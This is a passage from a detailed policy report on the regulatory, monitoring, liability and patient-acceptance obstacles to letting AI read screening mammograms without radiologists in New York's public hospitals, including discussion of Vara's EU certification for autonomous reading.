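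A breast-screening trial would have to be much larger than the eye trial, where about a quarter of the patients had the disease, because breast cancer is much rarer. In ordinary screening, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a company would need about 33,000 women to include 198 with cancer, the number of patients with disease in the eye trial. AITIC was almost that size. Its AI flagged 241 of the 252 cancers that either strategy found, or 96 percent, well above the sensitivity target for IDx-DR. It cleared only about 64 percent of the other women, which is below the IDx-DR target for specificity. Low specificity matters less for a filter, because a filter doesn't decide whom to recall.

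A company could therefore present AITIC to the FDA as evidence. But the study's 96 percent figure excludes interval cancers, and the FDA would probably want data from American hospitals, particularly on tomosynthesis.

The harder difference is that a mammography filter would replace radiologists who already read women's mammograms. IDx-DR brought an eye test into primary care clinics, where many patients might otherwise have gone without one. A test that misses one case in eight can still do a lot of good there. For mammography, the FDA could reasonably ask whether women would be worse off without the radiologist, as well as whether the software is accurate. A company could answer that radiologists miss cancers too and that a filter spares many women needless tests, but it would need to compare the filter directly with radiologists to prove that the trade-off is worthwhile.

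Katz can't make this application himself unless his hospitals develop the software. He could help a manufacturer by supplying old mammograms with known outcomes or by hosting a trial. That would be more useful than lobbying the state, because a change in the law would have little effect without an authorised product.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has made it easier to sell AI that helps radiologists. In June 2025, seven years after proposing the change, it moved detection and diagnosis software from its strictest device class to the middle one (Carey, *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*). The new definition still describes the software as an aid to a clinician.

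Under FDA guidance updated in January 2026, some programs that advise doctors don't count as medical devices and so don't need the agency's review. One condition is that the software must not analyse medical images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. That excludes software that reads mammograms, though a language model that works from a patient's written records might qualify.

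#### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, made the boldest request for deregulation. It asked the FDA to conditionally exempt the four categories in the table from 510(k) review. The Federal Register (2025) published the petition for public comment in December. The exemption would have let a manufacturer assess the risks of a new product itself and decide how to monitor it after release.

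The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026, a week after Katz spoke. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency didn't accept that a company with one cleared product could be trusted to test the next. It reviewed several years of clearances for one type of software and found that it had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those companies already had an authorised product.

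Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software unsafe. The FDA disagreed, giving the example of screening mammograms, where a doctor often can't tell whether the software's warning is right without a biopsy and so may not discover an error until it has affected the patient.

That reasoning would be a problem for Katz. If the FDA doubts that radiologists can catch the software's mistakes when they look at the images, it will presumably want even stronger safeguards when no radiologist does. The petition didn't ask for autonomous reading, and even Harrison.ai had relied on radiologists as a safeguard.

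Carey reported that most of the comments opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology (ACR) had asked its members for their views, and those who replied wanted patient safety to remain the agency's highest priority. Radiologists have an interest in the outcome, but the FDA's main reasons for refusing the petition concerned testing and would hold no matter who had raised them. Harrison.ai maintains in its response, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), that it never wanted to reduce safeguards and that American patients are worse off because they get new tools later than patients elsewhere. The FDA's refusal doesn't address that second point. Slow review can also harm patients if it delays software that would have found their cancers.

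#### Approving changes in advance

The FDA offered manufacturers another way to move faster, called a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes a maker expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying each time. In June 2026, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), published in the Federal Register, set out the agency's rules for one class of imaging software with such plans. The class covers software that measures things in images, not software that reads mammograms, but similar plans could help a filter. In London and Aberdeen, the AI flagged a different share of women than researchers had planned, and a hospital would need to correct such shifts quickly.

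The rules for that class require the maker to keep a version history and explain how it will tell users about changes. A hospital that let AI clear mammograms would need this information because a new version could miss different cancers than the old one did. But the maker couldn't use the plan to turn an aid into an autonomous reader, since the FDA generally expects changes under such plans to stay within the original intended use.

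AI products have kept reaching the market under the stricter system. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, by Carey's count. In the second quarter of 2026, it authorised 86 AI devices across medicine, 84 of them through 510(k), according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The other two, authorised through De Novo, created categories for neurological classification and burn wounds. At that rate, the agency does not seem to be blocking AI in general. The lack of an autonomous mammography reader may be due as much to the companies as to the FDA, since they have little reason to run an expensive trial for a use that the Mammography Quality Standards Act forbids.

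### New York's own rules

No equivalent of the Act covers X-rays of the chest, bones and other parts of the body, so New York's rules matter more. The state's Education Law treats diagnosing a human disease or physical condition as the practice of medicine. Only people with a licence or other legal authority may do it, and unlicensed practice is a felony.

It is unclear whether software "diagnoses" when it reports an X-ray as normal. A hospital could argue that the result is like a blood count from a laboratory machine, and that the doctor who ordered the test makes the diagnosis. IDx-DR works roughly this way; under its instructions, physicians review the results and advise patients about referrals. But a normal radiology report includes the radiologist's judgement that nothing on the image needs attention. The doctor who receives the report usually relies on that judgement, and many would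 not feel able to check it. A cautious hospital would want the state to settle the question before it relied on that argument.

To take part in Medicare, a hospital must also have a radiologist supervise its X-ray services. The radiologist has to interpret only the examinations that the medical staff decide need a radiologist's expertise, but whoever interprets an image must sign the report. New York's hospital code has similar provisions.

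Hospitals can already have another qualified practitioner read some X-rays instead of a radiologist. For example, an emergency doctor could look at a patient's ankle X-ray with the AI's marks in view and sign the report. The hospital's medical staff could extend this to more examinations without state approval. This would save radiologists' time but take up emergency doctors' time, and emergency doctors might miss more than radiologists would. A system in which no person reads the image would need new rules.

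#### AI bills of 2025 and 2026

New York has passed or considered several AI laws since 2025, but the best-known ones don't make Katz's plan easier to carry out. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers of the most advanced general AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't change the rules on medical practice.

Senate Bill S7263, introduced in 2025, would make companies liable for chatbots that give advice or take actions that would count as unlicensed practice if a person did the same. It covers medicine, among other professions. The bill might not apply to mammography software, which isn't a chatbot, but it suggests that at least some legislators, unlike Katz, want tighter limits on AI in licensed professions.

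New York could amend its Education Law so that using an FDA-authorised device as intended doesn't count as unlicensed practice, and change its hospital code to accept reports without a practitioner's signature. It could make both changes before a product exists, but for mammograms they would not take effect unless Congress also changed the federal law.

### Medicare's conditions for payment

Medicare's definition of a screening mammogram includes a physician's interpretation of the results. The definition is in the Social Security Act, the federal law that governs Medicare, so officials can't change it when they update the fees. A mammogram that no physician interpreted might not qualify as the service Medicare covers.

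A hospital could then lose more than the physician's fee. The savings estimates above assumed that Medicare would keep paying $115.47 per examination for the machine, the technologist and the building. Without that money, the hospital would lose another $7.1 million on 61,300 cleared examinations if Medicare covered all the women. Katz's hospitals would lose less, because many of their patients aren't on Medicare, but the loss could still exceed any saving.

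Medicare pays the physician's fee for a hospital radiology service only if a physician personally provided the service and the interpretation is in a written report for the patient's record. A hospital that billed $63.11 for a mammogram no physician had read would be claiming payment for work no physician did. It could avoid this by billing only for the technical part, but the problem with the definition would remain.

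Medicare's coverage of other X-rays doesn't depend on a definition like this. The hospital would lose the physician's fee but could probably still bill for taking the image, as long as it met the conditions for taking part in Medicare.

Medicare can pay for autonomous AI once the rules allow it. Tests like IDx-DR have had a billing code for an automated analysis and report since 2021, and Medicare later set a national price for it. In breast imaging, the nearest development is a temporary code that takes effect in January 2027. Hall reported that it will help track the use of software like Mammo Risk that estimates future risk from images. An autonomous mammography reader would need a code for a different service, and a fee that covers the software and monitoring while still saving Medicare money.

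New York has more influence over what Medicaid pays, but that wouldn't solve the main problem, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act applies no matter who pays for the examination.

### The changes needed for mammograms and for X-rays

For mammograms, the changes would most sensibly come in this order:

1. A manufacturer tests software that clears mammograms without a doctor and obtains FDA authorisation for that use. It can start now, because radiologists can go on reading every mammogram during the trial, as they did in AITIC.
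2. Congress amends the Mammography Quality Standards Act so that authorised software can interpret some mammograms and a report on them doesn't need a physician's signature.
3. The FDA rewrites its mammography regulations. It would have to decide whose name goes on the report, how hospitals audit the software and whether they must search for missed cancers in a state registry.
4. Congress changes Medicare's definition of screening mammography, preferably in the same bill as the second step, and Medicare sets a fee.
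5. New York makes clear that using the software isn't unlicensed medical practice and adjusts its hospital code.

The second step is probably the hardest, because Congress would have to drop the requirement that a doctor take part in cancer screening. Radiologists would oppose that change, and many patients would find it alarming. Congress could model the wording on the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill under which AI could qualify to prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it and the state concerned allowed it. A similar clause for mammograms would leave the final choice to each state, so New York's decision would matter as much as Katz assumed.

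For other X-rays, the list is shorter and probably doesn't require an act of Congress:

1. A manufacturer obtains FDA authorisation to clear a particular kind of X-ray, such as a chest X-ray, without a doctor. It would need a separate authorisation, or at least more evidence, for bones, joints or the abdomen.
2. Medicare changes its hospital rules so that a report can go out without the signature of the person who interpreted the image, and decides what to pay.
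3. New York changes its hospital code and clarifies its law on medical practice.

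## The European approval of autonomous reading, and its safeguards

In the European Union, a company can already sell the kind of software that Katz's plan needs. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that its AI had been certified to report some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. It is the first breast AI anywhere with this permission, according to the company's press release, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), on the website of its investor VI Partners. Autonomous AI already existed for other kinds of images, including IDx-DR for photographs of the eye and ChestLink for chest X-rays.

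### What the certificate allows

The certificate lets Vara put a CE mark on its product, which medical devices generally need before a company can sell them in the EU. A notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has authorised, assesses the device, rather than a central agency like the FDA. Vara hasn't named the body that assessed its software, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. Notified bodies don't normally publish their reasons for a product of this type, so outsiders can't check which evidence persuaded this one. They can check the evidence for IDx-DR because the FDA published a summary of the trial and its decision.

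The permission covers only organised screening, in which a programme invites all women in a certain age range at fixed intervals. It doesn't cover women with symptoms. In the United States, women or their doctors usually arrange mammograms, so a New York hospital might not meet this requirement even if the certificate applied there.

At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal. European programmes normally use two radiologists for each examination. In October 2025, Vara obtained a certificate for its AI to act as an independent second reader, according to Vara (2025). A programme could combine the two modes, with no radiologist reading the clearly normal examinations and one radiologist plus the AI reading the rest, which is essentially Katz's plan. If the AI cleared 57 percent, the share it tagged as normal in PRAIM, radiologists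 would do about 43,000 readings for 100,000 women instead of 200,000.

Vara's announcements don't give the share of examinations the AI may clear or the number of missed cancers the notified body considered acceptable. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* advertises adjustable thresholds, so both numbers could differ between sites. National guidelines determine whether a screening programme may use autonomous reading, and no programme is required to use it.

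### How ATMON monitors a site

Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), which checks how the AI performs at each screening site. ATMON first sets the site's operating point, the threshold that determines how many examinations the AI clears there.

As in London, an AI's scores can shift with the equipment, so each site needs its own threshold. In a study of 55,916 women by DeVries and others, an AI would have recalled 48.3 percent of women at the threshold chosen beforehand, and 13.0 percent after the researchers adjusted it. A software upgrade on the mammography machines also roughly tripled the AI's recall rate. The University of St. Gallen reported that in another study, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 percent and improved accuracy. But the AI still performed poorly on one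 type of machine, so each site also needs a way to turn it off.

In a post on the day of the announcement, Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, listed what ATMON tracks. The other two columns give the author's own estimates of what each signal could reveal and how soon.

| What ATMON tracks | What a change could reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| System health | Images aren't reaching the AI | Hours |
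| Mammography hardware | A new machine or upgrade may shift the scores | The same day |
| Daily performance signals, probably including the share of examinations cleared | Scores are drifting up or down | Days to weeks |
| Recall rate | The site is recalling too many or too few women | Weeks |
| Cancer detection rate | The site is missing many more cancers | Months to years |

If these signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading, in which radiologists read every examination. This switch can be automatic, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

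In its announcements, Vara doesn't give the limits or the conditions for turning autonomous reading back on, or explain what happens to women whose mammograms the AI cleared before the alarm. Returning to full reading protects only women screened afterwards. To protect the earlier ones, radiologists would have to read the cleared images. That might mean a few hundred examinations if the alarm came within a week, but tens of thousands if it took a year.

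Autonomous reading also limits a useful way to monitor the AI. Vara's *Challenging the status quo*, an older account of the company's monitoring, describes regular checks of how often radiologists overruled the AI. Those checks would no longer cover the examinations the AI clears.

### Why missed cancers are a slow alarm

Counts of the cancers that the AI misses arrive too late to be a good warning. In this report's own example, a site clears 30,000 examinations a year at Lubarsky's rate of 3 errors per 10,000, so it should expect 9 missed cancers a year. If the error rate doubles, it should expect 18.

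Even if the hospital knew about every missed cancer, chance could hide the difference. When the average is 9, the count reaches 15 or more about 4 percent of the time, so the hospital might set its alarm at 15 to avoid frequent false alarms. If the average doubled to 18, the count would still be below 15 about one time in five.

The hospital also wouldn't know about most of the missed cancers for a long time. If they came to light evenly over the two years after each mammogram, doctors would have diagnosed only a quarter of that year's missed cancers by the end of the year in which the error rate doubled. The hospital would have to detect a rise from about two cancers to four or five, and some of the women would have gone elsewhere for their diagnosis.

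A higher starting rate would make the change easier to detect, but not sooner. The old examinations used to test Transpara had an error rate of about 12 per 10,000, including interval cancers. At that rate, the site would expect 36 missed cancers a year, and a doubling to 72 would eventually be unmistakable.

The cancer detection rate is available sooner, but it would barely change. If the AI clears 60 percent of examinations, this site screens 50,000 women a year in total and, at PRAIM's rate of 6.7 per 1,000, finds about 335 cancers. Nine more misses would reduce that to 326, but chance alone often changes such a count by 18 or more.

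Vara's early monitoring data had the same problem. *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, Bunk and colleagues, 2022) compared 23,453 examinations with AI support to 37,019 without it, from six German screening units over nine months. The odds of finding a cancer were 11 percent higher with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 6 percent lower to 31 percent higher.

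Random checks would find few missed cancers. The savings estimate above assumed that radiologists would check one in 20 cleared examinations, which here would be 1,500 a year. On average, those would include about one missed cancer every two years, or about one a year if the error rate doubled. The checks could still reveal blurred pictures or badly positioned breasts. Radiologists would probably find more missed cancers by checking the examinations that scored just below the threshold.

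The site can detect a problem much faster by tracking the share of examinations the AI clears. It screens about 1,000 women a week, and the AI normally clears about 600. With only chance variation, that number would fall between 570 and 630 in about 19 weeks out of 20. If a new machine lowered the scores and the AI cleared 660, the site could notice within a week, without waiting for diagnoses. DeepHealth tracked a similar measure for its own software, the share of suspicious results, and found that it stayed stable over a year.

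A stable share of flagged examinations doesn't prove that the AI is still accurate, because it could flag the usual number of women but the wrong ones. ATMON should be good at catching problems like those in London and Aberdeen, where scores shifted or images went missing, but it would be much slower to catch a gradual loss of accuracy that left the share unchanged.

### The evidence behind the certificate

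Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for its certificate, but PRAIM tested assisted reading, with radiologists reading every mammogram. The Next Web raised this objection and concluded that it doesn't make the certificate unsound, but that screening programmes should keep the difference in mind. MedTech Dive reported that Vara also funded the study.

Some indirect evidence supports autonomous reading. PRAIM's researchers calculated that the AI group would have had almost the same detection rate if nobody had read the tagged examinations. AuntMinnie reported that Vara and two hospitals had earlier tried a similar filter on nearly 1.2 million old mammograms from eight German sites. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a simulation of a similar system, notes that the simulation assumed no change in how radiologists read, and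 calls for prospective studies and monitoring.

The lack of evidence on tomosynthesis, which most American centers use, is a bigger problem for New York. Vara's press release describes the company as certified for both 2D mammograms and tomosynthesis. But in March 2025, a product register on the website Grand Challenge still listed only 2D mammograms as the software's input. PRAIM ended in 2023, so it presumably didn't test the software on tomosynthesis.

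Muff responds that a study can't settle whether an AI is safe, because even the best model may perform differently outside the study. He thinks safety should be judged by how the system performs in daily use. Vara has monitored its AI on every case for seven years, and its website lists a total of 7.2 million readings. Muff also expects the certificate to allow larger prospective studies of autonomous reading.

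This answer is partly persuasive. Radiologists have been reading alongside Vara's AI for years, so the company should know how many cancers they found in examinations the AI had tagged as normal. With data from cancer registries, it could also count the interval cancers. Figures on that scale would be better evidence than PRAIM of how many cancers the filter misses, but outsiders can judge them only if Vara publishes them. RT Medical, a Brazilian website, reported after the announcement that no peer-reviewed study had evaluated the autonomous mode in live use.

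### When the EU's duty of human oversight begins

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it and override or stop it if necessary. Muff describes this as keeping a human "on the loop", meaning someone supervises the system without approving each result. Vara presents ATMON as its way of meeting the requirement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of the duty for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Vara's press release correctly uses the future tense for what the Act "will require", but Muff's post is written as if the duty were already in force.

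The duty may apply to Vara's product even later. The Act exempts systems already on sale before August 2028 unless the maker significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and that deadline could apply where a public body runs the screening programme.

The European Commission can also limit the duty where medical device law already gives at least equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a proposed revision of the device law could go further and limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. For the next few years, patients will therefore depend mainly on the device rules, national guidelines and Vara's own monitoring for protection.

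### Whether any programme has adopted it

No screening programme appears to have adopted autonomous reading by early December 2026. Vara's website lists none, and Muff wrote in September that programmes wouldn't adopt it "tomorrow". More than half of Germany's organised screening programme uses Vara's software, according to the press release, but that doesn't show that anyone uses it for autonomous reading.

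The Stockholm hospital that replaced one of the two readers of each mammogram with AI has gone further than most hospitals, but a radiologist still reads every mammogram there. In the first year, cancer detection rose by 15 percent and recalls fell by 11 percent, according to Lunit, which makes the software.

Official advice has become more favorable to AI. Vara reports that Italy's national health institute recommended AI triage for organised screening in January 2026, and that the EU now prefers double reading with AI to double reading without it. Italy's recommendation came eight months before the certificate, when no product had permission to leave mammograms unread. Guideline committees have had only three months to consider a product with that permission, so the lack of adoption doesn't yet show whether it is safe.

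### What a New York hospital could copy

American rules keep a New York hospital from using Vara's autonomous mode, but the hospital could start monitoring its existing AI in the same way while radiologists still read every examination. It would learn the normal range of each signal at each site. It should also count the cancers radiologists find in examinations the AI would have cleared, because it can't do this once radiologists stop reading those examinations.

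The hospital should also keep its own records, because Vara runs ATMON and so judges its own product, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the autonomous mode on. A guide for hospitals from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, includes questions to ask suppliers about their monitoring. An earlier draft by the college advised hospitals to report AI errors through their usual incident system, share audits with one another, and take particular care after any change to the AI or the scanners.

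Carey (2025), in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, reports that radiologists in Cleveland noticed that software for measuring calcium in the heart's arteries performed differently after an update. If nobody were looking at the images, a hospital would have to detect a change like that from its own measurements.

New York's hospitals would also need separate figures for different groups of patients. Kundu (2025) found that mammography AI performed notably worse in certain subgroups, and proposed automatic alerts when performance drifts. A hospital-wide average could hide a problem in a small group, but separate counts for each group would take longer to show a clear change.

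Returning to full reading by radiologists may be the hardest safeguard to copy. If the AI normally clears 60 percent of examinations, radiologists would have two and a half times as many to read when it is switched off. A short interruption would be manageable, because screening results can wait a few days and Katz's radiologists can read for several hospitals from one place. But a faulty software update could affect all 11 hospitals at once, and the extra work might last for months. To make the safeguard reliable, the hospital system would have to keep some of the radiologists whose posts Katz hopes to cut, or pay an outside practice to be on standby.

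## Who would answer for a missed cancer, and who would have to agree

Even a well-monitored AI would miss cancer in some women. Today, a woman whose cancer was missed can find out which doctor signed her report. Under Katz's plan, no doctor would have signed it, and American law doesn't yet settle who would answer for the mistake. Even if the law allowed the plan, patients and the hospitals' own doctors might resist it.

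### One missed cancer in court

Suppose a woman has a screening mammogram at a New York hospital and gets a normal result. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and a specialist can see the cancer in her old images.

If a radiologist signed the report, the patient can sue the radiologist for malpractice. She has to show that the radiologist fell short of what a competent colleague would have done, and that the delay in diagnosis left her worse off. The miss alone doesn't prove negligence, because competent radiologists miss cancers too, so each side hires experts to argue over whether a careful reader would have seen this one. The hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, and sometimes of doctors under contract. Her primary care doctor is unlikely to be held liable for relying on a specialist's report. If the radiologist used AI, she could also sue its maker,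 but the maker would argue that the software only advised a doctor, who made the decision. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of ethical and legal questions, describes traditional doctrine as placing liability squarely on clinicians.

If the law changed and an AI cleared her images alone, she would probably argue that the hospital was careless in choosing the software, setting the threshold or monitoring the results, since no doctor would have read the images. The threshold could look bad in court, because setting it means accepting some missed cancers so that radiologists have less to read. The hospital could answer that it followed the maker's instructions and that women as a group did no worse. If the court accepted that, she might get nothing, even if almost any radiologist would have seen her cancer. A court could instead hold the AI to the standard of a competent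 radiologist, which would help her a great deal.

The patient's primary care doctor could face more legal risk than before. If the hospital treated the AI's result like a blood count, as it might under New York's licensing law, a doctor who can't read mammograms would be responsible for interpreting one.

The maker could no longer blame a radiologist, but the patient would have to show that the product was defective or that the maker failed to warn of its limits. According to the review, errors are hard to trace when nobody can explain how the software reached its result. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Devices with a 510(k) clearance generally don't get that protection. If an autonomous reader went through the strictest process, patients might have more reason to trust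 it but be less able to sue its maker.

Since 2018, New York's deadline for suing over a missed cancer has been counted from when the patient discovers the mistake, or should have discovered it, with an outer limit of seven years after the mistake. The change is known as Lavern's Law, after Lavern Wilkinson, who died of lung cancer after doctors at Kings County Hospital failed to tell her about a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray. The hospital belongs to the system Katz now runs. A hospital that lets AI clear mammograms should therefore expect some claims years later, and would need to keep the images, the AI's scores and a record of which software version it used.

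### Seth's argument that the risk moves to patients

Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist, made the liability argument against Katz in AuntMinnie. He thinks that without a radiologist, no one is clearly responsible, and the hospital, the doctor and the vendor can dispute who is. He writes that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. He concludes that removing the physician shifts risk onto patients "without a system prepared to absorb it".

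Seth is also chief medical innovation officer at Rad AI, which depends on radiologists to buy its reporting software. In June 2026 the company announced a deal covering five hospital campuses and more than 16 outpatient imaging centers, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI, Yale New Haven Health System Collaborate on New Reporting System* (2026). Even so, he considers it highly likely that autonomous reading will become viable, given broad testing, clear regulations and a system that protects patients when errors occur.

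He doesn't quote any vendor's contract, and terms probably vary. A disclaimer binds the hospital that signed it, so it could stop the hospital from recovering what it had to pay a patient. It wouldn't by itself stop the patient from suing the maker, because she didn't sign it.

A contract could partly close the gap he describes. A hospital could refuse to buy an autonomous reader unless the maker agreed to pay for its errors. The maker of IDx-DR, an eye test that works without a specialist, has already said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do this. A hospital could also promise to treat the AI's misses as it would a radiologist's.

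A statute could go further and compensate women without making them prove that anyone was careless. The United States already does this for vaccine injuries, through a fund paid for by a tax on each dose. Lawmakers could put a similar charge on each mammogram that an AI clears.

The savings estimates above left out the cost of either arrangement. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that about 17,000 malpractice suits a year lead to $4 billion in payouts in the United States. That averages roughly $235,000 per suit. By this author's calculation, 19 suits at that average would use up the filter's estimated saving of $4.39 million per 100,000 women at Medicare's fees, and six would use up the estimated $1.29 million saved by a hospital that pays salaries. A fund that paid the same amount for each of the 33 additional missed cancers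 would need about $7.8 million.

This is only a rough guide, because the average covers every kind of malpractice and many women with a missed cancer never sue. A no-fault fund for AI alone would also hold software to a stricter standard than radiologists, who miss cancers every year without compensating most of the women. Still, if the hospital or maker had to pay, it would have more reason to choose a cautious threshold than under Seth's scenario, where nobody clearly has to pay.

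### What mock jurors decided

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, that tested how 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan, although an AI had correctly flagged it. In the case they read, the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered permanent damage, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

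The researchers randomly gave each juror one of two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after getting the AI's result. The mistake and the harm were the same in both, but nearly 75 percent of jurors given the single-look version found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent of those given the other version.

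An earlier experiment gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical cases of a missed abnormality. Its lead author, Michael Bernstein, warned that a radiologist who misses something an AI found could fare worse in court than one who misses it without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Penn State reports that the mock jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, or when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

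Something similar happens with advice about treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the American evidence shows that jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject the AI's advice.

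This would matter for the mammograms that radiologists still read under Katz's plan, because the AI would have flagged all of them. At the Johns Hopkins rates, radiologists would read about 38,700 flagged mammograms per 100,000 women and recall about 7,600 women. They would overrule the AI about 31,000 times, and any of those decisions could be a missed cancer. Jurors might be more forgiving if the AI had given an intermediate score instead of a strong warning, but the experiments didn't test that.

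Radiologists couldn't easily protect themselves by looking twice either, once without the AI's opinion and once with it. They would know before opening the images that the AI had flagged them, unless the hospital mixed in examinations that the AI had cleared. The safer choice for the radiologist would be to recall more women, which Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said causes patients anxiety and leads to further tests. Fear of lawsuits was already the third most common source of stress in a survey of breast radiologists, affecting more than 52 percent, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

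When AI clears a mammogram alone, the hospital's position matters more than the radiologist's. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that people held hospitals more responsible for an error, and said they were more likely to complain or sue, when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone. People reacted less harshly when the doctor had judged independently and worked closely with the AI. Under Katz's plan, no doctor would be involved for the women the AI cleared, so his hospitals might face angrier patients than hospitals that use AI to assist radiologists.

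These were all reactions to short written stories. A real jury hears experts, sees the images and argues about the verdict. It might be persuaded by evidence that the AI missed fewer cancers than radiologists do.

People also disagree about who should be liable. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) found that 66.0 percent of the American public and 57.3 percent of physicians thought the physician should be responsible for an error made with AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor responsible (43.8 versus 32.9 percent). *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41 percent preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

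### Would women accept a mammogram that no doctor reads?

Most women in the surveys would not agree to AI replacing radiologists. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed women who came for screening at a Dallas hospital in 2023. It also cites two earlier surveys of women's views on mammograms. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (Singh, Crean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed patients at a Dublin breast clinic, half of whom had come because of a symptom.

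| Survey | Respondents | AI reading alone | AI with a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 518 | 4.4% accepted it | 71.0% preferred AI as a second reader |
| Dublin | 1,534 | 10.4% agreed, 66.9% disagreed | 61% agreed |
| Earlier survey cited by Ozcan and colleagues | 922 | 77.8% had reservations | not given |
| Earlier survey cited by Ozcan and colleagues | 800 | 94% wanted radiologists always to produce their own report | 77% supported AI as a second reader |

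Doubts about accuracy explain only part of this reluctance. In Dallas, 58 percent of the women thought AI was at least as good as a radiologist at finding breast cancer, yet hardly any wanted it to read scans alone. In Dublin, 66.1 percent would prefer a radiologist even if AI were shown to be more accurate. A successful trial might therefore change fewer minds than Katz would hope.

When Ozcan and colleagues asked women who should answer for a cancer that AI missed, 57.7 percent said everyone involved and 14.9 percent said the manufacturer. In Dublin, 73.7 percent would hold both the radiologist and the software developer responsible for an error they made together.

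The Dallas sample is a poor match for the patients at New York's public hospitals. Only 14.8 percent of the women screened took part, two-thirds of them had a college degree, and 43 percent had an income above $100,000. Black women were less likely than white women to accept AI reading their mammograms, and Black and Hispanic women were more worried about bias. Acceptance could be even lower among Katz's patients, but not by much, since it was only about 4 percent in Dallas.

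*Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes a more positive survey from Sweden, which found strong support for fully autonomous reading, though women trusted doctors and AI working together the most. Support was lower in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy. Swedish women may trust their screening programme more. Answers could also depend on how the question is put. A woman might be more willing to accept AI if she heard that it would save her from a likely false alarm, or that the alternative was a longer wait.

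Katz could offer women a choice, and 74.1 percent of those surveyed in Dallas thought hospitals should ask permission before using AI on their mammograms. The savings would depend on how the choice was offered. If only 4.4 percent opted in and the AI cleared 61 percent of their examinations, radiologists would be spared fewer than 3 in every 100 readings. The hospital would save far more if the AI read mammograms alone unless women asked for a radiologist, since many people keep the default. But that policy would be harder to defend to a woman who later said she hadn't understood that no doctor would look.

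### The doctors' union

The union Doctors Council responded to Katz on 6 April 2026. Its president, Frances Quee, wrote that the union was "deeply disappointed" by his remarks and called on the hospital system to "value healers over algorithms". According to the statement, members welcome technology that improves care as long as it strengthens physicians' expertise and doesn't replace it.

The statement doesn't discuss the evidence on mammograms or estimate how many jobs are at risk. It also doesn't make a demand, such as a ban on layoffs, so it is hard to tell what the union would accept. The union might not object to AI that covers vacant posts.

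Public employers in New York City can generally choose their own technology, but they must bargain over its practical effects on staff, such as workload. The union could ask for early notice of any autonomous system and a promise to cut jobs only as people leave. It could also seek a limit on how many flagged exams a radiologist reads in a shift, and legal protection for radiologists who overrule the AI.

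The hospital system would have to negotiate with several employers, because most of its doctors work for affiliates. When the union threatened to strike at four public hospitals in January 2025, the NYC Mayor's Office (2025) wrote to Quee and to representatives of two affiliates, PAGNY and Mount Sinai, warning of substantial risks to the hospitals. The threat shows that the union can put pressure on the city even when its members work for someone else. An affiliate might side with the union over AI if it stood to lose income from reading mammograms.

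### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

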